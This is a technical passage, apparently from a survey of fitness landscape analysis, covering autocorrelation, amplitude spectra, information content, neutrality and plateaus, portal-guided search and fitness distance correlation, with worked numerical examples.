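Weinberger tested the formula with walks of 2,048 steps on landscapes with N = 96. The measured correlation lengths were 25, 11 and 1.4 for K = 2, 8 and 48, compared with 31.5, 10.2 and 1.4 from the formula. He attributed the gap at K = 2 to two approximations that fail there. The random changes are no longer close to normally distributed, and the correlation length is so long that a walk doubles back on itself before the correlation fades.

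Part of the gap has another cause. The derivation averages over all the landscapes that the random tables could produce, but a walk takes place on only one of them. At K = 0 each table has just two entries, which lie equally far above and below their mean. A flip therefore changes a contribution into its opposite, not into an unrelated value, and ρ(1) on a single landscape is 1 − 2/N instead of 1 − 1/N. The corresponding estimate for any K is

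1 − (K + 1) / (N(1 − 2^−(K+1)))

For N = 96 and K = 2 this gives a correlation length of 27.5, closer to the measured 25. For N = 20 and K = 1 it lowers ρ(1) from 0.9 to about 0.87 and τ from 9.5 to about 7. By K = 9 the difference is negligible.

The correlation length ℓ can also give a rough count of local optima. Stadler describes a conjecture that a typical landscape has about one optimum for every region of radius ℓ. The estimate is the size of the space divided by the number of solutions within ℓ steps of a given one. On NK landscapes ℓ is about N/(K + 1), so we can compare the estimates with Ochoa and colleagues' counts for N = 18. At K = 17 the radius is 1 and a region contains N + 1 strings, so the estimate is again 2^N/(N + 1), which nearly matched the count. At K = 8 the estimate is 1,524 and the count is 1,669. Stadler reports that the conjecture has worked very well on a variety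 of optimisation problems, but it fails on the smoothest of these three landscapes, K = 2, where the estimate is about 8 and the count is 43.

### Splitting a landscape by interaction order

An amplitude spectrum shows how much of the variation in fitness comes from single bits, how much from pairs, and how much from larger groups. To calculate it, recode each bit as s = −1 for 0 and s = +1 for 1. Any fitness function on bit strings is then a sum of a constant, terms in single bits, terms in products of two bits, and so on:

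F = a₀ + Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + …

The order p of a term is the number of bits in its product. The amplitude Bₚ is the sum of the squared coefficients of order p, divided by the sum of all squared coefficients except a₀². The amplitudes add up to 1. If fitness is a sum of separate contributions from each bit, B₁ is 1 and the rest are 0.

The spectrum determines the autocorrelation. A flip changes the sign of a product of p bits if the flipped bit is one of them, which has probability p/N. The correlation of that product across one step is therefore (1 − p/N) − p/N, or 1 − 2p/N. Adding up the orders gives

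ρ(s) = Σ Bₚ(1 − 2p/N)^s

This formula explains an oddity of the three-bit landscape. Its mean fitness is 3.125 and its variance about 1.61. The average product of two neighbours' deviations from the mean is about −0.27, so ρ(1) is about −0.17. A negative number has no real logarithm, so τ is undefined. An exponential curve could not fit anyway, since it never goes below zero. Written out by order, the fitness function is

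F = 3.125 + 0.625s₁ + 0.125s₂ + 0.125s₃ + 0.625(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃) + 0.125s₁s₂s₃

Single bits account for 26% of the variance, pairs for 73% and the triple for 1%. Flipping one of the three bits at random reverses the sign of any given pair term two times out of three. Pairs therefore lower the correlation between neighbours, which is 0.26/3 − 0.73/3 − 0.01, or about −0.17. In general, a component makes neighbours unlike each other if its order is greater than N/2. A pair meets this condition on three bits, but on 100 bits only products of more than 50 bits do.

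Because the space is so small, shuffling the same eight fitness values at random over the cube would give an average ρ(1) of −1/7, or about −0.14, rather than 0. By this measure, the three-bit landscape is about as rugged as a random one.

*Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) derives the amplitude spectrum of the NK model. The amplitude of order p is proportional to the number of ways to choose p bits from K + 1. At K = 1, two thirds of the variance comes from single bits and one third from pairs. At K = 9, the largest share, about a quarter, comes from groups of five, and none comes from groups of more than ten.

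The spectrum depends only on how many bits interact. In *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, Nowak and Krug (2015) found that the arrangement of the local peaks depends on which bits interact. For example, nine bits can interact in three separate blocks of three, or each bit can interact with the next two along a ring. Both landscapes have the same expected autocorrelation, but the blocks use 22 coefficients, including the constant, and the ring uses 37. In Nowak and Krug's simulations of uphill walks, the number of coefficients correlated with most of the properties they measured.

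The correlation is also a poor indicator of how many peaks an individual landscape has. The number of peaks in Durrett and Limic's landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1 varied enormously. Yet ρ(1) must lie between 1 − 4/96 (0.958) and 1 − 2/96 (0.979) for all such landscapes, because they contain only single-bit and pair terms.

The spectrum also does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. One bit may change only the size of another's effect, or it may reverse the effect. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two bits reverses the other's effect, as when two changes are harmful separately but beneficial together. Srivastava and colleagues review proofs that a landscape with n peaks and no ties must contain at least n − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis. The converse does not hold, since a large landscape can have a single peak even when almost every pair of positions shows reciprocal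 sign epistasis. The rule can also fail when there are ties. The three-bit landscape has two peaks but no strict case of reciprocal sign epistasis, because equal neighbours lie between the peaks.

Neidhart and colleagues also calculated spectra for four landscapes measured in experiments. Independent effects and random noise were enough to fit a yeast landscape with six gene positions. Fitting a landscape of the fungus *Aspergillus niger* with eight positions also required a substantial pair component. Of two landscapes for a tobacco enzyme with nine variable positions, one was consistent with a group of six strongly interacting mutations, and the other had no convincing simple fit. None of the four matched the spectrum expected if correlation decays exponentially with the number of differing positions. These landscapes are small, and the tobacco data covered only 418 of the 512 variants,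 so the missing values were filled in with a linear model. Calculating a full spectrum directly requires the fitness of every solution, but a random walk can estimate ρ(1) on spaces much too large for this.

### The same correlation for every instance

For several standard optimisation problems, ρ(1) depends only on the size of the problem and the search operator. Stadler lists many such cases, called elementary landscapes, in which all the variation in fitness belongs to a single component, like one order of an amplitude spectrum. Their autocorrelation decays exactly exponentially, as Weinberger assumed, but the rate is the same for every instance with the same size and operator.

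For example, in a travelling salesman problem where distances are the same in both directions, ρ(1) is 1 − 4/n for any n cities if the operator swaps two cities in the tour, and 1 − 2/(n − 1) if it reverses a stretch of the tour. With 100 cities, the correlation lengths are about 24.5 and 49, whether the cities lie evenly around a circle, where the best tour is obvious, or are scattered over a map, where it may be very hard to find.

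The same problem arises in dividing n weights into two groups with equal totals. If fitness is based on the squared difference between the totals and the operator moves one weight at a time, ρ(1) is 1 − 4/n for any weights. When all the weights are equal and n is even, every split into groups of equal size is perfect, but another set of n weights with the same correlation length may have only one best division.

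For these problems, correlation length cannot separate easy from hard instances of the same size. It can still help in choosing an operator. For example, reversing a stretch of a tour gives a smoother landscape than swapping two cities. Correlation length also remains informative where instances mix several components in different proportions, and Stadler gives as examples the quadratic assignment problem and the travelling salesman problem with distances that depend on the direction of travel.

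### Information content

Vassilev, Fogarty and Miller (2000), in *Information Characteristics and the Structure of Landscapes*, proposed an alternative based on the shapes that occur along a walk. The analyst first replaces each change in fitness with a symbol, using a threshold ε:

- − if fitness falls by more than ε
- 0 if it changes by at most ε
- \+ if it rises by more than ε

Each pair of successive symbols then describes a small piece of the landscape. A rise followed by a fall is a peak on the walk, for instance, and a flat step followed by a rise is the end of a level stretch. There are nine possible pairs, six with different symbols and three with the same symbol twice. Let P(pq) be the proportion of pairs in which symbol p is followed by symbol q. The information content is

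H(ε) = −Σ P(pq) log₆ P(pq), summed over the six unequal pairs

H is an entropy, a measure of how varied a set of outcomes is. The logarithm has base 6 so that H is 1 when all six unequal pairs are equally common and no equal pairs occur. H is 0 if no unequal pair occurs.

Take a walk with the fitness values 3, 5, 5, 4, 6, 6, 6, 2, 3. The changes are +2, 0, −1, +2, 0, 0, −4 and +1. At ε = 0 the symbols are + 0 − + 0 0 − +, which make seven overlapping pairs. The pairs +0, 0− and −+ occur twice each, and 00 occurs once. The information content is therefore

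H(0) = −3 × (2/7) log₆(2/7) ≈ 0.60

Raising ε to 1 turns the two smallest changes into flat steps. The symbols become + 0 0 + 0 0 − 0. The unequal pairs are now +0, which occurs twice, and 0+, 0− and −0, which occur once each, so H rises to about 0.67. At ε = 2 only the fall of 4 is left, and H drops to about 0.31. At ε = 4 every step counts as flat, and H is 0. As the threshold rises, H reflects only the larger changes in the walk.

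Malan and Engelbrecht (2009), in *Quantifying ruggedness of continuous landscapes using entropy*, adapted this method to continuous spaces and produced a single score, the first entropic measure (FEM):

FEM = the largest value of H(ε) for ε between 0 and ε*

Here ε* is the smallest threshold at which the whole walk looks flat, which is 4 for the nine values. The symbols change only when ε reaches the size of one of the changes, so only the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and 4 need checking. Checking them gives an FEM of about 0.67. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig's definition in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Weight-Elimination Neural Networks* divides the pair counts by the number of symbols instead of the number of pairs. This lowers the example's score to about 0.63, but makes almost no difference on the 1,000-step walks they used.

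Taking the maximum over ε is especially important when fitness values are real numbers. Exact ties then almost never occur, so at ε = 0 the only unequal pairs are +− and −+, and H cannot exceed about 0.41. A larger ε introduces flat steps, so the other four unequal pairs can occur.

### Peaks, slopes and stability

H measures the variety of unequal pairs, which is different from how often a walk changes direction. A walk that strictly alternates between rising and falling has H(0) = 0.39. So does a long walk whose rises and falls are as random as coin tosses, although it changes direction only half as often. Partial information content measures changes of direction more directly. The analyst deletes every 0 from the symbols, then deletes any symbol that repeats the one before it. If the original string had n symbols and μ are left, then

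M(ε) = μ/n

At ε = 0 the nine-value series reduces to + − + − +, so M is 5/8. The series has two peaks, at the pair of 5s and at the three 6s. M is 1 for a strictly alternating walk and 0 for a flat one. *Information content of coevolutionary game landscapes* (2018) explains that both measures are used because H may capture ruggedness well but smoothness and flatness poorly.

A peak along the walk need not be a local optimum of the landscape, because it has been compared with only two of its neighbours. If the solution has 100 neighbours, some of the other 98 may be fitter.

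Density-basin information uses the three equal pairs that H leaves out:

h(ε) = −Σ P(pp) log₃ P(pp), summed over 00, ++ and −−

*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) describes h as a measure of the variety of flat and smooth areas. In the nine-value series at ε = 0, the only equal pair is a single 00, so h is about 0.25.

| ε | Symbols | H(ε) | M(ε) | h(ε) |
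|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + 0 − + 0 0 − + | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 1 | + 0 0 + 0 0 − 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 − 0 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low value of h is hard to interpret on its own. It is 0 on a completely flat walk or a steady climb, where every pair is the same, and also on a strictly alternating walk, where there are no equal pairs.

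Vassilev and colleagues also defined information stability, which is the threshold ε*. It equals the largest change in fitness over a single step and, unlike the other measures, is in units of fitness. *Landscape Analysis for Surrogate Models in the Evolutionary Black-Box Context* (2022) lists further variants that Muñoz and colleagues introduced in 2015. One is the maximum of H over all thresholds, which is the same idea as FEM. Another is M(0), and a third is the base-10 logarithm of the largest threshold at which M is more than half of M(0). This third variant indicates how large the ups and downs are.

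### Where the two methods disagree

An analyst can calculate autocorrelation and information content from the same walk, as *Scale-invariance of ruggedness measures in fractal fitness landscapes* (2016) does. Four simple landscapes on 100-bit strings show what each measure detects. In the first, fitness is the number of 1s. In the second, each 1 adds a different amount, and the amounts vary widely. In the third, fitness depends only on the first bit. In the fourth, each string's fitness is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives approximate values for a very long walk with single-bit flips.

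| Landscape | ρ(1) | H(0) | M(0) | FEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum of bits | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| First bit only | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Independent random values | 0 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Autocorrelation clearly separates the random landscape from the other three but does not distinguish those three from one another. They are all sums of single-bit terms, so ρ(1) must be 1 − 2/N for each, even though every flip changes fitness in the first two and 99 flips out of 100 leave it unchanged in the third. *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) also notes that correlation along a random walk fails to detect neutrality. H and M detect neutrality because flat steps have their own symbol.

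The information measures have the opposite weakness. The weighted sum has one peak and the random landscape has about 10^28, yet their FEM scores are 0.82 and 0.89. Each step of a random walk on a bit string flips an unrelated bit, so the walk goes up and down at random even on a smooth landscape. FEM can separate smooth from rugged landscapes better in continuous spaces, where a walk can keep moving in roughly the same direction and produce long runs of the same symbol on a smooth slope.

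FEM also depends on how much step sizes vary. The first two landscapes have the same kind of peak and the same autocorrelation, but their FEM scores are 0.39 and 0.82. When every step changes fitness by 1, raising the threshold has no effect until the whole walk becomes flat at once. When step sizes vary, there is a threshold at which about a third of the steps count as flat, and all six unequal pairs become common.

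Rescaling fitness can also change some measures but not others. Multiplying every value by a positive constant changes neither ρ(1) nor FEM, but a nonlinear transformation can change both. On 20-bit strings with fitness equal to the number of 1s, ρ(1) is 0.90 and τ is 9.5. If fitness is instead 2 raised to the number of 1s, ρ(1) falls to 0.77 and τ to 3.9. The order of the solutions is unchanged, so steepest ascent takes the same paths. H and M at ε = 0 do not change either, because they depend only on whether fitness rises, falls or stays the same. The amplitude spectrum also depends on the choice of scale. Neidhart and colleagues warn that a simple landscape can look complicated if an experiment measures a nonlinear function of the quantity that has the simple structure.

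Sahin and colleagues found a large disagreement between the two methods in software testing. They used EvoMaster, a program that searches for test cases for web services. Fitness measured how close a test came to making the software take a particular branch in its code. They ran 30 random walks of 1,000 steps on each of 23 services, using EvoMaster's mutation operator, and analysed 7,029 branches at ε = 0. Averaged over the services, autocorrelation was 0.87, information content 0.05 and partial information content 0.004. On LanguageTool, a large text-checking service, autocorrelation was 0.98 and information content 0.002.

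Flat stretches can produce the high autocorrelation that Sahin and colleagues read as evidence of a smooth landscape with few peaks, but they give a search no slope to follow. If fitness is 0 for the first 500 points of a walk and 1 for the next 500, ρ(1) is 0.997 even though fitness changes only once, and H(0) is about 0.008. The test-generation walks were mostly flat too. On average, the longest stretch without any change in fitness covered 82% of a walk.

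## Neutrality: plateaus and what they do to search

Flat stretches like those in the test-generation walks also occur in scheduling, logic problems, circuit design and evolutionary robotics. A search that accepts only improvements stops when it reaches a flat stretch, while a search that also accepts equally good solutions can wander across it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this wandering helps.

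### Kimura's theory and RNA folding

The study of neutrality began in molecular biology. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that a mammal population replaces a letter of its DNA about once every two years, which he considered too fast for natural selection to explain every replacement. He concluded that most mutations that spread through a population are neutral and do so by chance. In *Deceptiveness and Neutrality*, Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues (2009) contrast Wright's hills with the resulting picture, in which a population drifts for long periods among genotypes of equal fitness, with short bursts of improvement in between.

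RNA is a concrete case of neutrality that researchers could compute. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of letters that folds back on itself where matching letters pair up, and many different sequences fold into the same structure. If fitness depends only on structure, these sequences have equal fitness. Stadler reports that RNA folding simulations showed that neutrality can dominate how a population evolves.

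Newman and Engelhardt (1998), in *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular species*, found that a more general model shares two features with RNA folding. As sequences get longer, a set of common structures accounts for nearly all sequences. The sequences that share a common structure also form a network that percolates, or extends through the whole space, so a few changes to any sequence are enough to reach a member of the network. In a random-graph model of RNA, a network is connected and spans the space if the fraction of neutral neighbours is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it breaks into one very large piece and several small ones.

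### Neutral degree, networks and portals

Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues (2011), in *The Road to VEGAS*, give the standard definitions:

- A neutral neighbour of a solution is a neighbour with the same fitness.
- The neutral degree of a solution is its number of neutral neighbours.
- A neutral network is another name for a plateau.
- A portal is a solution on a plateau that has at least one better neighbour.

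Biologists use slightly different terms. In Srivastava and colleagues' glossary, a neutral component is a connected set of genotypes with the same phenotype, such as the same RNA structure, and a genotype's robustness is the fraction of its neighbours that share its phenotype. Different phenotypes can have the same fitness, so a plateau may contain several neutral components.

On the three-bit landscape, four of the twelve neighbouring pairs have equal fitness: 001 with 011, 010 with 011, 100 with 101, and 100 with 110. They form two plateaus of three strings each, one at fitness 2 and one at fitness 3. The middle strings, 011 and 100, have a neutral degree of 2, and the four end strings have a degree of 1. The two peaks have no neutral neighbours.

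All six plateau strings are portals, some to the local optimum 000 and others to the global optimum 111. The only better neighbour of 100 is 000, but a neutral step from 100 to 101 or 110 brings the search next to 111.

Because of its ties, the three-bit landscape is an exception to the rule that two peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ivankov and Zorin showing that a version of the rule holds for landscapes with ties if several flips can count as one composite mutation. Here, one mutation can flip the first bit and the other can flip the last two. From 000, which has fitness 4, the first mutation gives fitness 3 and the second gives fitness 2, but both together give 111, which has fitness 6.

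### The neutral walk

Reidys and Stadler (1998), in *Neutrality in Fitness Landscapes*, observed that ruggedness was by then fairly well understood, but that very little was known about neutrality. Their neutral walk measures how far a search can travel without any change in fitness. Malan and Engelbrecht describe the procedure:

1. Choose a random starting solution.
2. Find all the neutral neighbours of the current solution.
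3. Move to one that is further from the start than the current solution is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neutral neighbour is further away, and report the number of steps.

A walk from 001 first moves to 011, its only neutral neighbour, which is one flip from the start. It then moves to 010, two flips from the start, and ends there because the only neutral neighbour of 010 is 011. A walk from 011 ends after one step, since both of its neutral neighbours are ends of the plateau. Walks on the fitness-3 plateau have the same lengths, and walks from the two peaks have length 0. The average over all eight starts is 1.25 steps.

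With single-bit flips, each step adds 1 to the distance from the start, so a walk on N-bit strings has at most N steps. If fitness depends only on the first of 100 bits, every walk has 99 steps. The length indicates how far a plateau extends but not how many solutions it contains, since a narrow path from a string to its opposite and a completely flat landscape both allow a walk of N steps. The walk can also end early on a large plateau if every route onward first moves back towards the start. It does not record portals.

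### Measures on neutral networks

Vanneschi, Pirola and colleagues (2006), in *A Quantitative Study of Neutrality in GP Boolean Landscapes*, proposed four measures that describe each plateau separately. For a plateau P with |P| solutions, they are:

- The average neutrality ratio is the mean, over the solutions in P, of neutral degree divided by number of neighbours.
- The average fitness gain is the mean change in fitness from a random step off a random solution in P:

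Δf(P) = (1/|P|) · Σ [average of f(v) − f(s) over all neighbours v of s], summed over all s in P

- The non-improvable ratio is the share of solutions in P with no better neighbour, so it is 1 minus the share of portals.
- The non-worsenable ratio is the share of solutions in P with no worse neighbour.

For example, the neighbours of 101 have fitness 2, 6 and 3, so the changes are −1, +3 and 0, which average 2/3. The average is also 2/3 for 110 and 1/3 for 100. The average fitness gain of the fitness-3 plateau is therefore 5/9, or about 0.56. The table treats each peak as a plateau with one solution.

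| Plateau | Fitness | Neutrality ratio | Fitness gain | Non-improvable | Non-worsenable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 010, 011 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 101, 110 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 000 | 4 | 0 | −1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 6 | 0 | −3.33 | 1 | 0 |

Vanneschi and colleagues used the measures to study why one version of a problem is easy for genetic programming and another is hard. The task was to evolve a logical formula that returns "true" when an even number of its inputs are true. Fitness was the share of input combinations the formula got wrong, so lower was better. Formulas could use XOR ("one or the other but not both") and NOT in the easy version, but only NAND ("not both") in the hard one.

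Vanneschi and colleagues enumerated both spaces for small formulas with two inputs. The XOR space had 5,552 formulas, and 4,164 of them formed a single plateau at fitness 0.5. Each remaining formula was its own plateau, either perfect or completely wrong, one mutation away from the large plateau. The NAND space had 1,446 formulas on 31 plateaus. Nine of these plateaus had a fitness of 0.25, the last level before a perfect score. On each of the nine, more than 60% of the formulas had no better neighbour, and five had no portals. Vanneschi and colleagues call such plateaus trap networks, and the XOR space had none.

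Samples of much larger spaces with four inputs showed a similar contrast, with few ways to improve from good plateaus in the NAND version. The traps are a plausible reason for the difficulty, but perfect formulas were also rarer in the small NAND space. They made up 0.6% of that space, compared with about 12% of the small XOR space, so random guessing would succeed about 20 times as often in the XOR space. *A Comprehensive View of Fitness Landscapes with Neutrality and Fitness Clouds* later applied similar measures to another logic problem, the multiplexer, and recommended them only as broad indicators of difficulty.

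### Adding neutrality to NK landscapes

Ties practically never occur in a standard NK landscape, so researchers have modified the model to produce them. NKp landscapes, which Lionel Barnett introduced in 1998, set each table entry to 0 with probability p. NKq landscapes, from Newman and Engelhardt, replace the real-numbered entries with random whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Technological landscapes keep the original tables but round the total fitness to one of M values. Neutrality increases with p and decreases as q or M grows. Reidys and Stadler developed a more general framework, additive random landscapes, for adjusting ruggedness and neutrality together.

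In an NKp landscape, each fitness contribution is 0 with probability p. A flip that replaces K + 1 contributions leaves fitness unchanged only if all of them are 0 both before and after, which has probability p^(2(K+1)). For p = 0.9 and N = 64, the expected neutral degree is about 34 at K = 2 and about 10 at K = 8. Fit solutions have few contributions of 0, so plateaus become scarcer as fitness rises.

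In an NKq landscape, an increase in one contribution can also cancel a decrease in another. With q = 2 and K = 2, a flip replaces three contributions that are each 0 or 1, and their sum stays the same with probability 20/64. For N = 64 this gives a neutral degree of 20. Marmion and colleagues measured the averages below on 10,000 random solutions per setting.

| q | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 |
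|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Geard, Wiles and colleagues compared the two variants and found that their structures differ significantly, so a result for one kind of neutrality may not hold for another.

### Local optima networks with plateaus

A local optima network needs a new definition of a node when optima are plateaus. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* defines a node as a plateau on which every solution is a local optimum under the weak definition, so a single portal disqualifies a plateau. If 000 on the three-bit landscape had fitness 3 instead of 4, it would join the plateau of 100, 101 and 110. That plateau has portals to 111, so the network would have only one node.

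Basins also become probabilistic. The climber moves to the fittest neighbour if it is at least as good as the current solution, chooses at random when several neighbours tie for fittest, and stops when it reaches a node. Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that a climb from s ends at node i. The basin of i contains every solution for which pᵢ(s) is above 0, and its size is the sum of these probabilities. The weight of the edge from i to j is

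wᵢⱼ = (1/|bᵢ|) · Σ pᵢ(s) · p(s → bⱼ), summed over all s in bᵢ

Here |bᵢ| is the size of basin bᵢ, and p(s → bⱼ) is the average of pⱼ over the neighbours of s. If there are no ties, every pᵢ(s) is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

For example, a two-bit function with f(00) = f(11) = 3 and f(01) = f(10) = 1 has peaks at 00 and 11. The peaks tie, so a climb from 01 or 10 ends at each with probability 1/2. Each peak's basin contains the peak and both lower points, and its size is the sum of their probabilities of reaching that peak, 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. A random step from any member of 00's basin leads to the basin of 11 with probability 1/2, so the edge from 00 to 11 has a weight of 1/2.

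The study enumerated NKp and NKq landscapes with N = 18. For the same K, more neutrality meant fewer optima, a larger basin for the global optimum and a shorter path to it. However, the fitness of an optimum was less closely related to the size of its basin. With more neutrality, a random step was more likely to stay in the same basin on NKp landscapes but less likely to on NKq landscapes.

### Does neutrality help a search?

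The main argument in favour of neutrality is that a search can drift along a plateau until it finds a portal, without losing fitness. Barnett compared populations on landscapes with and without percolating plateaus. Populations without them climbed quickly and then stayed trapped at a local optimum, while those with them drifted for long periods but kept finding improvements. Newman and Engelhardt likewise found that populations reached a higher maximum fitness on landscapes with more neutrality.

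The main argument against neutrality is that a plateau gives a search no direction. Rounding the three-bit fitness values to the nearest multiple of 3 illustrates both arguments. Every string except 111 then has fitness 3. The local optimum at 000 disappears, so a drifting search can reach 111 from anywhere, but fitness rises only on the last step. The search soon finds 111 with three bits, but would practically never find the all-ones string with 100.

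Drift can also lead a search away from a good portal. Suppose two hill climbers test random neighbours on the original three-bit landscape. The drifting climber moves to any neighbour that is not worse, while the strict climber accepts only improvements. From 100, the drifting climber reaches 111 half the time and the strict climber never does. From 101 and 110, the strict climber always reaches 111, but the drifting climber succeeds three times out of four because it sometimes drifts back to 100 and ends at 000. Averaged over all eight starts, drifting lowers the success rate from 62.5% to about 57%.

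Populations drift differently from single solutions. According to *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, their movement over a plateau is partly deterministic. Beaudoin and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a very large population concentrates on solutions with a high neutral degree, whose offspring are less likely to be worse. This concentration can slow the discovery of portals, because a solution whose neighbours all have the same fitness as it does is not a portal.

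Malan and Engelbrecht point out that a population crossing a plateau can look as if it has converged on a local optimum, because its fitness stops changing. A rule that ends a run after a fixed period without improvement may then stop a search that is still moving towards a portal.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Vanneschi and colleagues recount one dispute over whether artificially added neutrality helps genetic programming. In 2002 Tina Yu and Julian Miller published *Finding needles in haystacks is not hard with neutrality*, and three years later Mark Collins criticised the work in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*.

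*Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* reports evidence that neutrality can help search. An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 100 searched 18-bit landscapes for the global optimum, evaluating at most a tenth of the space. For each type of landscape, the study tuned the mutation and crossover rates, then ran the algorithm 100 times on each of 100 landscapes. For a given K, the success rate rose with neutrality, and the differences were nearly always statistically significant. The exceptions were mainly NKq landscapes with little neutrality and NKp landscapes with very high K. The comparison does not isolate the effect of drift, though, because adding ties also changes the number of optima and may let several strings share the top fitness. The paper limits its conclusions to problems whose plateaus percolate in a similar way.

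Beaudoin and colleagues tested neutrality on both easy and deceptive problems. They generated 16-bit landscapes with a chosen distribution of neutral degrees, then set each plateau's fitness by the distance from its centre to the centre of the best plateau. Under the easy rule, increasing fitness led towards the best plateau from nearly everywhere. Under the deceptive rule, fitness fell from 1 to 0 over the first quarter of the maximum distance from the best plateau and then rose to 0.9 at the far end, so fitness led the search away from the best plateau in most of the space.

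Adding neutrality made the deceptive landscapes easier and the easy ones harder. In both cases, the correlation between fitness and distance to the optimum moved closer to zero. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 ran ten times on each of 30 landscapes per setting, for 50 generations each time. The landscapes remained fully deceptive or fully easy up to an average neutral degree of about 5. The difference between the two kinds shrank between 5 and 7, and above 7 the algorithm succeeded about 70% of the time on both.

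Neutrality can therefore help search when it weakens a misleading slope, but it can also do harm by weakening a useful one. Part of the gain on deceptive landscapes may instead come from plateau size. Plateaus tend to grow as the neutral degree rises, so the best plateau may have become larger and easier to find.

The way researchers add neutrality can also confound a comparison. One common method is a redundant encoding, in which several bit strings represent the same solution. Flipping one bit can lead to different solutions depending on which of these strings is used, so the encoding adds neighbours as well as ties. To separate the two effects on NK landscapes, Correia and Fonseca compared a neutral encoding with an ordinary one and with a redundant one that had the same neighbourhoods as the neutral encoding but no neutrality.

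### Using portals to guide a search

If drift is useful mainly because it finds portals, a search might do better by choosing where on the plateau to look. Marmion and colleagues built an algorithm called VEGAS (Varying Evolvability-Guided Adaptive Search) to do this. It remembers every solution it has evaluated on the current plateau and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the remembered solution with the highest score.
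2. Evaluate one of its untested neighbours, chosen at random.
3. If the neighbour is better, move to it and start a new list. If it is equal, add it to the list.

The score of solution i is

rᵢ + C · √(log n / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of neighbours of i tested so far, n is the total tested across all remembered solutions, and rᵢ is a reward that is higher when the tested neighbours of i rank well in fitness. The reward favours solutions that look likely to be portals, while the second term favours solutions with few tested neighbours. C sets the balance between the two.

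Marmion and colleagues compared VEGAS, with C = 100, with three other algorithms. The first accepts only improvements. The second, the netcrawler, moves to any neighbour that is equal or better. The third keeps a record of the plateau, as VEGAS does, but chooses from it at random. Each algorithm made 100 runs of 100,000 evaluations on NKq landscapes with N = 64, for K = 2, 4, 6 and 8 and q = 2, 3 and 4, restarting whenever it seemed stuck. It was hard to tell when the netcrawler was stuck, because in preliminary runs with K = 4 and q = 2 it made up to 27,950 moves on the same plateau.

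For K = 4, 6 and 8, VEGAS and the random-choice method both found significantly better solutions than the netcrawler and the strict climber at every q. At K = 2, however, the netcrawler did best for q = 2 and q = 3, and the strict climber appeared to do best for q = 4. VEGAS was significantly better than random choice in four of the twelve settings and tied with it in the other eight.

Most of the benefit therefore came from remembering the plateau rather than predicting where its portals were. The value of C also supports this. At C = 100, with 1,000 neighbours tested in total, the second term of the score is about 83 for a solution with 10 tested neighbours and about 79 for one with 11. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as is usual in this kind of formula, they can hardly ever outweigh that difference. At this setting, VEGAS mostly spreads its tests evenly over the plateau. In the examples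 with K = 4, 6 and 8, versions with C below 1, which rely more on the reward, generally did worse and sometimes lost to random choice.

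## Searchability: how well fitness guides a search

Searchability depends on the search as well as the landscape, and so does whether drifting across a plateau helps. On the three-bit landscape, steepest ascent succeeded 50% of the time, the strict climber 62.5% and the drifting climber about 57%, even though all three flip one bit at a time and so have the same optima, autocorrelation and plateaus. A searchability score is therefore meaningful only for a specified search process. Malan and Engelbrecht point out that a problem can have high searchability for one algorithm and low searchability for another.

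Biologists study a related property, navigability, which is how well an evolving population can find its way to high fitness. Srivastava and colleagues write that studies of navigability commonly assume every mutation along the way must raise fitness, and that navigability's links with ruggedness are complex and sometimes counterintuitive. On the three-bit landscape, a path of rising fitness leads to 111 from five of the other seven strings, but steepest ascent reaches 111 from only three of them.

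Some measures of searchability describe global guidance, which is how well fitness guides a search toward the global optimum. Others describe local guidance, which is how likely a single step is to improve fitness.

### Fitness distance correlation

In artificial intelligence, a heuristic function estimates how far a state is from the goal. Jones's dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), treats fitness in the same way. If fitness were a perfect guide, it would rise steadily as the distance to the optimum shrank. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, turned this idea into a measure. For n sampled solutions with fitness fᵢ and distance dᵢ to the nearest global optimum, the fitness distance correlation is

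FDC = (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / (σ_F σ_D)

Here f̄ and d̄ are the means, and σ_F and σ_D are the standard deviations. When fitness is maximised, the classes are:

- −0.15 or below: easy, because fitness rises towards the optimum
- between −0.15 and 0.15: difficult, because fitness and distance are barely related
- 0.15 or above: misleading, because fitness rises away from the optimum

Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues note in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance* that Jones set these thresholds empirically. For values near zero, he also recommended checking a scatter plot of fitness against distance. On one test problem, the correlation was 1 in half the space and −1 in the other half. The two cancelled out, but the plot showed a clear X shape.

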